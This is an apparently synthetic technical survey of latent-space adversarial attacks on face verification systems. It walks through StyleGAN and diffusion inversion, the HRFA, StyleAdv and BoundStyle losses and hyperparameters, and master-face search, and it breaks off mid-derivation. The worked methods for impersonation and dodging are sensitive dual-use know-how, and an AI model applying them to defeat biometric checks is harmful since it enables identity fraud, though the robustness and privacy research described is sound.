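# Latent-space adversarial attacks on face verification with generative image decoders

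## Face verifiers, adversarial images and face generators

A face verifier compares two face images and classifies them as showing the same person or different people. Phones use verifiers to unlock the screen, and border authorities use them to check travellers against their documents. An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning system produces a wrong output. The changes are usually hard or impossible for people to notice.

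Most researchers who make adversarial images change the pixels directly. In a latent-space attack, the attacker instead changes the latent code, a compact list of numbers that a neural network called a generator turns into a whole face. The attacker searches for a change that flips the verifier's decision while the picture still resembles the original.

Researchers attack face verifiers to find weaknesses before fraudsters do, and to train more robust models on the images that fool the verifiers. Others want to protect photographs from unwanted recognition. *StyleAdv* (Le and Carlsson, 2024) describes software that edits a portrait before its owner posts it, so that automated systems fail to match it.

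### From two photographs to one answer

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the stages of a face verifier. A detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. Alignment then shifts, scales and rotates the face so that landmarks such as the eyes fall in standard positions. Some systems also correct for pose or lighting at this stage. A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and a final step compares this embedding with that of another face image.

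The early stages, face detection and alignment, substantially affect accuracy. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) tested Google's verifier on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of about 13,000 photographs. The verifier got 98.87% of pairs right with a fixed centre crop and 99.63% with a face detector and extra alignment, which removed about two thirds of the errors.

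Cropping and resizing also limit the image detail an attacker can use. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on 15 ordinary verifiers, 9 defended ones and 2 commercial services, detects and aligns every face, then resizes it to 112 × 112 pixels. A generated portrait of 1024 × 1024 pixels loses most of its fine detail in this process.

FaceNet's embedding has 128 numbers, scaled so that the list always has length 1 when treated as a vector. Its designers trained the network on triplets: one photograph of a person, a second photograph of the same person, and a photograph of somebody else. The training penalised the network unless the first two embeddings were closer together than the first and third, by a set margin. The verifier then measures the squared distance between two embeddings. Writing $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, the distance is

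$$D(x_1, x_2) = \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|^2,$$

and the answer is "same person" when $D$ is below the match threshold. The distance runs from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for embeddings that point in opposite directions. Many papers report cosine similarity instead, which is 1 for identical embeddings and −1 for opposite ones. For embeddings of length 1 the two measures carry the same information, since the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

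Each verifier needs its own threshold. Schroff and colleagues found that the best threshold was 1.242 on nearly every split of LFW. The best thresholds for the 15 ordinary verifiers that Yang and colleagues tested ranged from 1.083 to 1.683. A pair of images at distance 1.3 would therefore match under some of these verifiers but not others, so distance alone does not show whether an attack has worked.

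A verifier makes a false acceptance when it answers "same person" for images of two different people, and a false rejection when it answers "different people" for two images of one person. The false acceptance rate is the share of different-person pairs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs a large public test of face recognition, calls these rates the false match rate and the false non-match rate, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

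Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a verifier measures five same-person pairs at distances 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, and five different-person pairs at 1.0, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

| Match threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.20 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
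| 1.45 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The right threshold depends on the use. Academic benchmarks usually choose the one that gives the highest overall accuracy on LFW, which has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so both kinds of error count equally. Security systems generally put more weight on false acceptances. NIST's revised guidance on digital identity lowered the maximum false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. A stricter threshold makes it harder to impersonate someone else but easier to avoid being matched with oneself, so an attack's success rate at one threshold does not apply at another.

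### Attack goals and access

Attacks on verifiers have two goals, dodging and impersonation. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call "obfuscation", the attacker alters one of two images of the same person so that the verifier rejects the pair. In impersonation, the attacker alters an image of one person so that the verifier accepts it as a match for a chosen other person. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) requires in both cases that the altered image still look to a human like the person it originally showed. Without this requirement, replacing one image with a photograph of a stranger would count as dodging, even though rejecting the pair would be correct.

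*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), which deals with physical attacks, does not apply the condition. It defines dodging only as avoiding detection, and the attacks it reviews include conspicuous stickers and patterned glasses.

Impersonation is generally harder than dodging, as Yang and colleagues note. The reason is probably geometric. Two unrelated directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their squared distance is close to 2, above every threshold in that benchmark's set of ordinary verifiers. A dodging image can therefore move away from the original embedding in almost any direction, while an impersonation image must land near one particular point. Experimenters allow for this difference by permitting larger pixel changes for impersonation. In tests on 500 LFW pairs, *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*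 (2022) allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255 for dodging and 16 for impersonation.

Impersonation rates also need a baseline, because verifiers sometimes match photographs of different people even without an attack. In *Adv-TGD* (2026), a study of impersonation with a text-guided image generator, unaltered photographs passed as the target 4.31% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time for the combination of verifier and dataset with the highest rate.

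The attacker's access to the verifier matters as much as the goal. An attacker with white-box access has the verifier's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output changes when each input number changes slightly. An attacker with black-box access has neither the weights nor the gradients, though some black-box attackers can submit images and see the verifier's outputs.

In a common black-box method, the attacker makes an adversarial image against a verifier they have, called a substitute or surrogate, and then shows it to the real target. An image's success on a verifier other than the one used to make it is called transfer. *Adv-TGD* uses this method with three surrogates at once. Le and Carlsson's software has white-box access to one verifier and also queries the target, but only one to three times, to check whether the edit has gone far enough.

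### Changing pixels directly

Latent-space attacks make most sense next to the older method, the pixel perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, with respect to every pixel value. Each value then moves up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

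$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $J$ the loss. In the paper's best-known example, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. If a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs, and even a 112 × 112 colour image has 37,632. Random noise of the same strength does far less damage because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning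 to apply. They also noted that one adversarial image often fools several models with different designs, which is the basis of transfer attacks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times and pulls the image back whenever it strays too far. For a verifier, the embedding distance to a reference photograph $x_r$ takes the place of the classifier's loss. For dodging, each step is

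$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t, x_r))\big).$$

The step size α is usually much smaller than ε. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ resets it to the nearest allowed value. If ε is 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, a pixel that started at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, however many steps the attack takes. For impersonation, the plus sign before α becomes a minus sign, so the attack reduces the distance.

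Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main argument for treating PGD as a standard test. For several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the allowed range. The runs ended at many different adversarial images, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, so applying the conjecture to face verifiers is an extrapolation, although a widely accepted one.

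The limit ε bounds the size of the change at each pixel, which only roughly matches what people notice. A slight smile or a change of lighting alters many pixels by far more than 8 steps, so PGD with that limit cannot produce either one. Mądry and colleagues called for fuller measures of visual similarity. A face generator allows such changes because its latent code controls features of the face.

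### How StyleGAN turns a code into a face

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the training method behind most of the generators in this field. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ (a different function from the distance above) receives either a real training image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. The two compete over a single quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

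$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the contest ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than guess. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial images.

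At Nvidia, Karras, Laine and Aila developed StyleGAN, a GAN that makes a picture in two stages (*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2018). For faces, they trained it on 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr, aligned and cropped to 1024 × 1024 pixels.

The first stage is an eight-layer mapping network that converts a code $z$ of 512 random numbers, in a space called Z, into a second code $w$ of 512 numbers, in a space called W. The random inputs always follow the same bell-shaped distribution, which forces Z to bend around combinations of features missing from the training photographs, but W doesn't have that constraint. Karras and colleagues measured how sharply the picture changes, on average, over a tiny step between two codes. The score was 412 in the Z space of an older generator and 234 in StyleGAN's W, with lower scores meaning smoother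 change.

In the second stage, a synthesis network builds the picture. It starts from a 4 × 4 × 512 block of numbers that is the same for every face. Eighteen layers process this block, two at each resolution, and the resolution doubles after each pair until it reaches 1024 × 1024. Each layer has feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where some visual feature appears. At every layer, the network rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies it by one number and adds another, both computed from the code $w$. Because every layer removes the previous scaling before applying its own, the code fed to one layer mainly affects the features formed at that layer.

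Karras and colleagues generated faces using some layers' codes from one face and the rest from another. Codes for the coarsest layers, with resolutions up to 8 × 8, carried over pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Those for the next layers, up to 32 × 32, carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The remaining ten layers mainly changed colour and fine texture. Much of what distinguishes one person from another therefore probably depends on the first eight layers.

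In ordinary use, all 18 layers receive the same code $w$. The larger space W+ allows a different code for each layer. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) describes ordinary generation as the special case of W+ in which all the codes are the same.

In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) used W+ for inversion, the task of finding a code that reproduces a given photograph, because they could not get reasonable results in Z or W. The extra freedom of W+ also let them reproduce cats and cars with a generator trained only on faces, so a code in W+ need not produce a face. A code's distance from the average code gives some warning of this. The mean distance was about 31 units for the face codes they found and about 83 for the car codes. Later studies disagree about which space suits an attack best.

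Each layer of StyleGAN also receives a grid of random noise, which supplies details such as the exact position of individual hairs. When Karras and colleagues sampled new noise 100 times for the same code, hair and background shifted while identity and pose stayed the same. They judged this from the images and from how much each pixel varied, without measuring embedding distances.

| Quantity | Count of numbers |
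|---|---|
| Code in Z or W | 512 |
| Code in W+ | 18 × 512 = 9,216 |
| All noise grids together | about 2.8 million |
| Colour image, 1024 × 1024 × 3 | about 3.1 million |

An attack that searches W+ therefore adjusts about 340 times fewer numbers than one that changes every pixel of the full image. This holds only if the noise stays fixed, because an attack that also adjusted the noise grids would change almost as many numbers as the pixel attack.

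## How a search over latent codes changes the match decision

Fooling a face verifier through a generator requires a score for every latent code the search tries. The score has to favour faces that look like the original photograph but whose embeddings lie on the wrong side of the match threshold. *HRFA* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack of this kind on face verification. The name stands for High-Resolution Feature-based Attack, where "feature" means the latent code. The researchers attacked FaceNet through StyleGAN, starting from 3,000 portraits in CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Their goal was dodging, which meant making FaceNet reject the pair formed by a photograph and its altered copy.

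### The two stages of HRFA

The first stage is inversion. The search starts from a random code $z$, decodes it and measures the image distance $\|G(z) - x_0\|_2$, the length of the vector of pixel differences between the decoded image and the photograph $x_0$. It then changes the code in small steps, each in the direction that lowers this distance fastest, until the distance falls below a set limit. The generator's weights stay fixed throughout.

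The second stage starts from the code that the first stage found and brings in the verifier. The search now minimises

$$L(z) = \|G(z) - x_0\|_2 - \lambda \, D(G(z), x_0).$$

$D$ is the squared embedding distance from the previous section, or face distance for short, and λ is a positive weight. The loss is low when the decoded image is close to the photograph in pixels but far from it in the embedding.

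The minus sign corrects the plus sign that Ye and colleagues print. They define the verifier term as the face distance and write that they aim to lower it, which would make the two images match better, although their stated goal is to raise the distance to the threshold. Their printed stopping rule is also reversed. It continues the search only while the face distance is at least 1.6, so a search that began at a good inversion would stop at once. The experiments presumably used the correct sign, since the altered images ended up far from the originals. With the rule corrected, the search stops when the face distance reaches 1.6 or after 1,000 steps. The target of 1.6 left a margin above the match threshold of 1.1.

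The verifier's output depends on pixels, but the search can change only the code. The chain rule links the two. With $x = G(z)$, the gradient of the face distance with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z D = 2 \, J_G(z)^\top \, J_f(x)^\top \big(f(x) - f(x_0)\big).$$

The formula works from right to left. The difference $f(x) - f(x_0)$ points away from the original embedding. The table $J_f$ lists how much each number in the embedding changes when each pixel value changes slightly, and multiplying by its transpose turns the embedding direction into a pixel change. $J_G$ lists how much each pixel value changes when each number in the code changes slightly, and multiplying by its transpose turns the pixel change into a code change. For a 512-number code and a full-size image, $J_G$ would have about 1.6 billion entries, but software never builds it. Backpropagation, the method also used to train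 neural networks, computes the product layer by layer, first back through the verifier and then through the generator.

PGD backpropagates only through the verifier and changes the pixels directly. The latent search also multiplies the gradient by $J_G^\top$, which keeps only the part of the pixel change that a small change in the code can produce. If the verifier is sensitive to a fine checkerboard pattern that the generator cannot produce, only PGD can exploit it.

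If the inversion were perfect, $f(x) - f(x_0)$ would be zero at the start of the search. The gradient would also be zero, and the verifier would give the search no direction. In practice, inversion leaves some error, which makes the initial gradient nonzero. An attack can also add a small random change to the code before the first step.

### The weight on the verifier term

The weight λ sets how much image distance the search allows for a given increase in face distance. Suppose the search can reach two candidate images, and the verifier rejects a pair when the face distance is above 1.1.

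| Candidate | Image distance | Face distance | Loss with λ = 10 | Loss with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| B | 9 | 1.2 | 9 − 12 = −3 | 9 − 6 = 3 |

With λ = 10, candidate B has the lower loss, and the attack succeeds because 1.2 is above the threshold. With λ = 5, candidate A has the lower loss, and the verifier still accepts it. The two losses are equal at a λ of about 6.7.

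A large weight can also make the search change the image more than necessary. With λ = 10, a third candidate with image distance 20 and face distance 2.4 has a loss of −4, which is lower than B's. The search would therefore choose it over B, even though B already fools the verifier and looks much more like the photograph. Stopping the search soon after it crosses the threshold prevents some of this unnecessary change.

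Ye and colleagues used λ = 10 for faces and λ = 50 in separate tests on object classifiers. These values are of little use in other code because they depend on how pixels are scaled. Storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every image distance by 255, and λ would have to grow by the same factor to give the same result.

### Keeping the image close to the original

HRFA's pixel distance, like PGD's limit on pixel changes, only roughly matches what people notice. Shifting a face sideways by a pixel or two can produce a larger pixel distance than subtly reshaping the nose.

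Le and Carlsson replaced the pixel term in StyleAdv with two other penalties. Their loss is

$$L = \lambda_P L_P + \lambda_{SE} \|w' - w\|_2^2 - \lambda_{ID} L_{ID},$$

where $w$ is the code of the original photograph, $w'$ the edited code and $L_{ID}$ the embedding distance between the original and edited images. The perceptual loss $L_P$ is LPIPS, a measure that compares the activations two images produce inside a neural network and tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. The middle term penalises long edits in the latent space.

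Le and Carlsson set the perceptual weight to 1, the latent weight to 0.008 and the identity weight between 0.2 and 1, depending on the dataset. An edit of length 5 therefore adds 0.008 × 5² = 0.2 to the loss. Suppose that edit raises the embedding distance by 0.4. With the largest identity weight, the identity term subtracts 0.4, so the edit lowers the total loss as long as it adds less than 0.2 to the perceptual loss. With the smallest weight, the identity term subtracts only 0.08, so the edit always raises the total loss.

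StyleAdv also has a guided version, in which the user picks an attribute such as a beard or a different hairstyle. An existing editing tool supplies a target code $w_{tgt}$ with that attribute, and the search looks for the best blend of the two codes:

$$w' = \alpha \odot w + (1 - \alpha) \odot w_{tgt}.$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the code has its own blending weight. If a number is 0.4 in the original code and 1.0 in the target, a weight of 0.75 gives 0.55. The search adjusts the weights α instead of the code, so every number in the new code lies between its original and target values as long as the weights stay between 0 and 1. For impersonation, Le and Carlsson measure the distance to the target person's embedding and give that term a plus sign so that the search reduces it.

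Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, used a fixed limit instead of penalties. Their attack, BoundStyle, had to be fast enough to produce training images for more robust verifiers. It adds an edit δ to the code $l$ of the photograph and minimises a single quantity:

$$L(\delta) = \operatorname{sim}\big(F(C(G(l + \delta))),\; F(C(x_e))\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \beta.$$

Here sim is usually cosine similarity, $F$ computes the embedding, and $C$ crops and aligns the face, so the gradient also passes through the cropping step. $x_e$ is a different photograph of the same person, already stored in the verifier's database. This is closer to real use than HRFA's comparison of an image with its own altered copy. Only the edit budget β keeps the edited image close to the original.

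Each step computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, divides it by its largest entry and multiplies the result by a step size α (a different quantity from StyleAdv's blending weights):

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}, \qquad \text{then, if } \|\delta\|_2 > \beta, \quad \delta \leftarrow \beta \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

If the edit is longer than β, the second part shortens it to length β without changing its direction. For example, if a code has only two numbers, β and α are both 3, the edit is (1, 2) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.4), then dividing the gradient by 0.4 gives (0.5, −1), and the step moves the edit to (−0.5, 5). This edit has a length of about 5.02, so both numbers are multiplied by 3/5.02, giving about (−0.3, 2.99).

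Shapira and colleagues tested budgets β of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, with the step size equal to the budget. After the division, the largest entry of the gradient is exactly 1, so every step is at least β long, and usually several times longer because the code contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nearly every step therefore overshoots the limit, and the rescaling brings the edit back to length β. As a result, most of the 30 steps change the edit's direction but not its length. In one test, the share of pairs still accepted fell by less than one percentage point when the number of steps rose from 30 to 50.

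The version that Shapira and colleagues used to train verifiers differs in three ways. It takes 3 steps instead of 30 to save time, it rescales the edit after every step, even when the edit is shorter than β, and it compares the edited face with the clean version of the same photograph. That comparison again makes the gradient zero at a perfect inversion, so the attack starts from a random edit inside the budget.

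| Attack | What keeps the image close | When the search ends |
|---|---|---|
| HRFA | Penalty on pixel distance | Face distance of 1.6, or 1,000 steps |
| StyleAdv | Penalties on perceptual distance and on the length of the edit | A check shows that the target verifier rejects the pair, or the steps run out |
| BoundStyle | Maximum length β for the edit | 30 steps |

A fixed budget makes verifiers easier to compare, because each is tested with edits up to the same length. With penalties and early stopping, stronger verifiers receive larger edits, so success rates can be equal even when the faces changed by very different amounts. However, BoundStyle tends to use its whole budget even when a smaller edit would have been enough. The budget also measures distance in the latent code rather than in the image, so two edits of the same length can differ greatly in how much they visibly change the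 face.

### Finding the code of a real photograph

All three attacks depend on inversion when they start from a real photograph. The fastest method is an encoder, a neural network trained on many examples to turn a photograph into a code in one pass. Abdal and colleagues noted that encoders usually have trouble with photographs unlike those in their training data. StyleAdv uses an encoder called e4e. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021), which introduced e4e, describes a trade-off between distortion (error in the reconstruction) and editability (how well the face responds to later edits). Codes in W+ reproduce photographs more accurately than codes in W but are harder to edit well. The e4e encoder produces codes in W+ that stay fairly close to W.

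The slower method, used in HRFA's first stage, is optimisation, which adjusts a code for one photograph at a time. Abdal and colleagues minimised the sum of the average squared pixel difference and a perceptual loss, which compares activations at four layers of VGG-16, a network trained to classify images. Pixel differences alone did not produce good reconstructions. For faces, starting from the average code gave a final loss of 0.309 in the paper's units, compared with 0.351 from a random code. Shifting a photograph 140 pixels to the right before inversion raised the loss to 0.782, so the face must be in the position that the generator learned.

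These findings raise doubts about the inversions in HRFA, which started from random codes and used only pixel distance. Ye and colleagues argue that a well-trained StyleGAN is reversible, but they don't say whether they searched W+ or one of the smaller spaces, Z and W, where Abdal and colleagues' inversions failed.

In later work, Abdal and colleagues first found a code in W+ and then optimised StyleGAN's noise grids as well. This recovered fine detail that no code could reproduce and raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, from about 20 to as much as 45 decibels. On a 0-to-255 scale, that corresponds to a drop in typical pixel error from about 26 steps to between 1 and 2. An attacker could fit the noise during inversion and then hold it fixed, which would recover the detail without adding millions of variables to the attack's search.

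*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (Roich, Mokady and colleagues, 2021) introduced pivotal tuning, which changes the generator instead. The method first uses optimisation to find a code in W, called the pivot, that approximately reproduces the photograph. It then holds the pivot fixed and adjusts the generator's weights until the pivot decodes to almost exactly that photograph. Roich and colleagues compare this to throwing a dart and then moving the board. Because the pivot lies in W, the face should still respond well to edits. An optional loss term penalises changes to the images that other codes produce, which keeps the adjustment local.

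Roich and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs. They used ArcFace, a popular face recognition network, to measure how similar each photograph was to its unedited reconstruction.

| Inversion method | Identity similarity | Equivalent squared distance | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4e encoder | 0.75 | 0.50 | Under 1 second |
| Optimisation in W | 0.80 | 0.40 | About 1 minute |
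| Optimisation in W+ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 4.5 minutes |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.90 | 0.20 | Under 3 minutes |

The third column assumes cosine similarity, as is usual with ArcFace. The same experiments also showed the trade-off with editability. One pose edit turned the head by an average of 15 degrees for codes in W, about 11 degrees for codes in W+, and 14.9 degrees with pivotal tuning.

Extra optimisation in the first stage does not necessarily help. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) tested pivotal tuning with more first-stage steps and found lower distortion but poor editability. A code that reproduces the photograph very closely may therefore be a bad starting point for an attacker's search.

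BoundStyle combines all three methods. An encoder supplies a first code, 150 optimisation steps improve it, and pivotal tuning then adjusts the generator. Shapira and colleagues needed about nine days on one graphics processor to prepare their training set of 52,269 image pairs this way, but they had to do it only once.

### Inversion error and the success of an attack

Inversion error can look like a successful attack, because the reconstruction has a different embedding from the photograph even without an edit. Suppose a photograph is at distance 0.7 from a second photograph of the same person, and the threshold is 1.1. The reconstruction is at distance 1.0 from that second photograph, and the edited face is at 1.15. The attack counts as a success, but inversion caused 0.30 of the 0.45 increase and the edit only 0.15. For another person, the reconstruction alone might cross the threshold.

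The effect appears to be large. In figures from Roich and colleagues, the average squared distance between the e4e reconstructions and the original photographs was 0.50, nearly half of a threshold of 1.1. The comparison is rough because every verifier has its own scale, but an error of that size could change the decision for many pairs already close to the threshold.

StyleAdv can count reconstruction error as a successful attack because it uses e4e and compares the edited face with the original photograph. Its thresholds for two ArcFace verifiers are about 0.41 and 0.42. If these are cosine distances, as their size suggests, an average e4e reconstruction, at 0.25, is already about 60% of the way to the threshold. Le and Carlsson's published algorithm also runs its first check on the plain reconstruction. If the verifier rejects that image, the search stops after one small update and the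 result counts as a success.

HRFA has the same weakness because it also measures the distance to the original photograph. Ye and colleagues do not report how far the plain reconstructions were from the originals. Pivotal tuning should reduce the problem for BoundStyle, but its reconstructions are still imperfect, with an average similarity of 0.90.

A simple control would separate the effect of the edit from that of inversion error. The experimenter runs every unedited reconstruction through the verifier, reports how many it rejects, and counts only the remaining pairs as possible successes for the edit. Another option is to attack faces that the generator made, as Ye and colleagues did with objects in their tests on classifiers. The starting code is then exact, so there is no inversion error, but the results may not carry over to photographs.

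### Editing the detail that inversion lost

Le and Carlsson use inversion error in the residual attack, the second variant of StyleAdv. The attack keeps the photograph's latent code fixed and searches over the residual, which is the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction. The residual contains whatever the generator did not reproduce, such as fine skin texture or an unusual background.

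A second encoder turns the residual $R$ into two grids of numbers, a scale $s$ and a shift $t$. At the generator layer with a resolution of 64 × 64, these modify the feature maps $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h \cdot (1 + s) + t.$$

With the true residual, this step restores some of the lost detail, so the search starts from a better reconstruction than the code alone gives. The search then changes the residual to increase the embedding distance, while penalizing the perceptual difference and the size of the change. Le and Carlsson gave the identity term a weight between 1 and 10, compared with 0.2 to 1 in the ordinary version.

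This variant is closer to a pixel perturbation than its place in a StyleGAN attack suggests. The layer sizes imply that the residual enters its encoder as a 256 × 256 colour image, which has about 197,000 numbers, roughly 21 times as many as a code in W+. Changes to the residual act on particular places in the image instead of on features such as age or expression. Le and Carlsson describe the method as adding invisible noise. Its results are therefore weak evidence about what edits to facial features can do, even though a face generator produces the altered image.

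### The larger codes of diffusion models

Many newer attacks replace StyleGAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. The models described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) remove noise from a latent code instead of from the pixels. A separate encoder first compresses the image into the code, and a decoder turns the denoised code back into an image.

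The code is a grid with the same layout as the picture. An image of $H \times W$ pixels becomes a grid of $h \times w$ cells with $c$ numbers each, where $H/h = W/w = f$. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this type, uses $f = 8$ and $c = 4$. A 1024 × 1024 image then has a code of 128 × 128 × 4 = 65,536 numbers, about seven times as many as a W+ code and 1/48 as many as the image's RGB values.

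The milder compression makes inversion much easier, because one pass through the encoder gives a code that decodes to nearly the same picture. Le and Carlsson's later attack, *DiffPrivate* (2025), reproduced finer detail with Stable Diffusion than StyleGAN could. However, each cell mostly describes its own small patch of the image. Editing a few cells can change the texture of a cheek without recognisably changing the face, so a search over this kind of code gives less assurance of a natural change such as a smile. Shapira and colleagues found signs that DiffPrivate's images contain imperceptible noise as well as visible edits. Edit budgets also do not carry over between the two kinds of generator, because an edit of length 3 in one latent space has no fixed relation to an edit of length 3 in the other.

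Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, left out the noise-removal process altogether and searched the codes of Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. Their targets were object classifiers, but the way they limited the change would work for faces too. They wanted no pixel to move by more than 16 steps out of 255. PGD's method of resetting pixels does not work here, because encoding the corrected image again would disturb the code, and no simple limit on the code corresponds to the limit on the pixels. They added a penalty instead:

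$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \max\big(0,\; |x_{\text{adv},i} - x_i| - \varepsilon\big).$$

The search can exceed the limit, but doing so adds a penalty: a pixel value that changes by 10 steps adds nothing to the sum, and one that changes by 20 steps adds 4. Shaar and colleagues also smoothed the change to the code every ten steps of the search, because a long search tended to build up small local artefacts.

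Attacks that use the full diffusion process are also slow, because producing one image takes many steps and the attack needs a new image for every update. In Shapira and colleagues' timing tests, DiffPrivate took about 79 seconds per image and BoundStyle about 8. *DiffProtect* (2023) lists slowness as a drawback of its own method, which searches the code of a diffusion autoencoder. This type of model has a separate code for the image's overall content, so it is closer to StyleGAN in that respect.

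The other difficulty is that a diffusion model tends to undo the attack. It has learned to remove anything that looks like noise, which can include the change that fools the verifier. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) weakens this effect by adjusting the input that the model normally receives in place of a text description. A further term keeps the structure of the face close to the original.

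*DiffAttack* (2026) searches for new weights instead of a new latent code. It trains small add-on layers for a denoising model, whose own weights stay fixed, to steer the result towards an adversarial identity. The attack adds a fixed amount of noise to the photograph's code. In each round, the model predicts this noise, the attack subtracts it to get a clean code, and the decoder produces the face. Because the search changes weights, a limit on the length of a latent edit does not apply to it.

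### Searching without gradients

An attacker without access to gradients can still search a latent space by trial and error. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, used such a search to find master faces, which are single images that a verifier accepts as a match for many different people. A master face does not have to resemble any particular photograph, so the search needs neither inversion nor a penalty on image distance.

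A code's score is the number of people in a dataset whose photographs match the decoded face. This count has no useful gradient, because a slight change to the code usually leaves it the same and otherwise changes it by a whole number. Shmelkin and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, the algorithm draws random codes of 512 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, decodes them, counts the matches and keeps the best codes. It then shifts the distribution towards those codes for the next round.

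Most random codes score poorly, and scoring each one requires generating a face and computing its embedding. To decode fewer of them, Shmelkin and colleagues trained a small neural network during the search to predict which codes would score well. In each round, the algorithm draws 1,000 codes and uses the network's predictions to choose 22 to decode and score. To cover more people, they removed everyone the first master face matched and repeated the search for the rest. Fewer than ten faces matched over 40% of the people in LFW for each of three verifiers.

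The same kind of search could be used for a dodging attack if the score were the embedding distance minus a penalty for changing the photograph. The short code helps because evolutionary methods become slower and less reliable as the number of values grows, so a search over millions of pixels would be much harder. However, Shmelkin and colleagues ran the verifiers on their own computers and could score as many faces as they liked. An attacker who had to submit every candidate to somebody else's system would need far more queries than the one to three that StyleAdv makes.

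## Theory and measurements of how latent edits differ from pixel perturbations

A pixel attack can change every pixel separately, while a latent attack can only make changes that the generator can produce. A toy generator with four output pixels is small enough to work out the difference by hand.

### A generator with four pixels

Suppose a generator turns a latent code of two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, into a row of four pixels:

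$$x = z_1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1) + z_2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1).$$

Raising $z_1$ brightens the whole row, while raising $z_2$ brightens the left pair of pixels and darkens the right pair. The two pixels in each pair are equal in every image this generator can make.

Suppose also that the verifier's sensitivity to the four pixels is $g = (3, 1, -1, -2)$. A slight brightening of the first pixel raises the face distance by three times the change, and a slight brightening of the last pixel lowers it by twice the change. In dodging, the attacker wants to raise the distance, so the best pixel change of any given length points in the direction of $g$.

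The latent attack has to convert $g$ into a change of code. Multiplying $g$ by the two columns gives (3 + 1 − 1 − 2)/2 = 0.5 for $z_1$ and (3 + 1 + 1 + 2)/2 = 3.5 for $z_2$. Decoding this change gives

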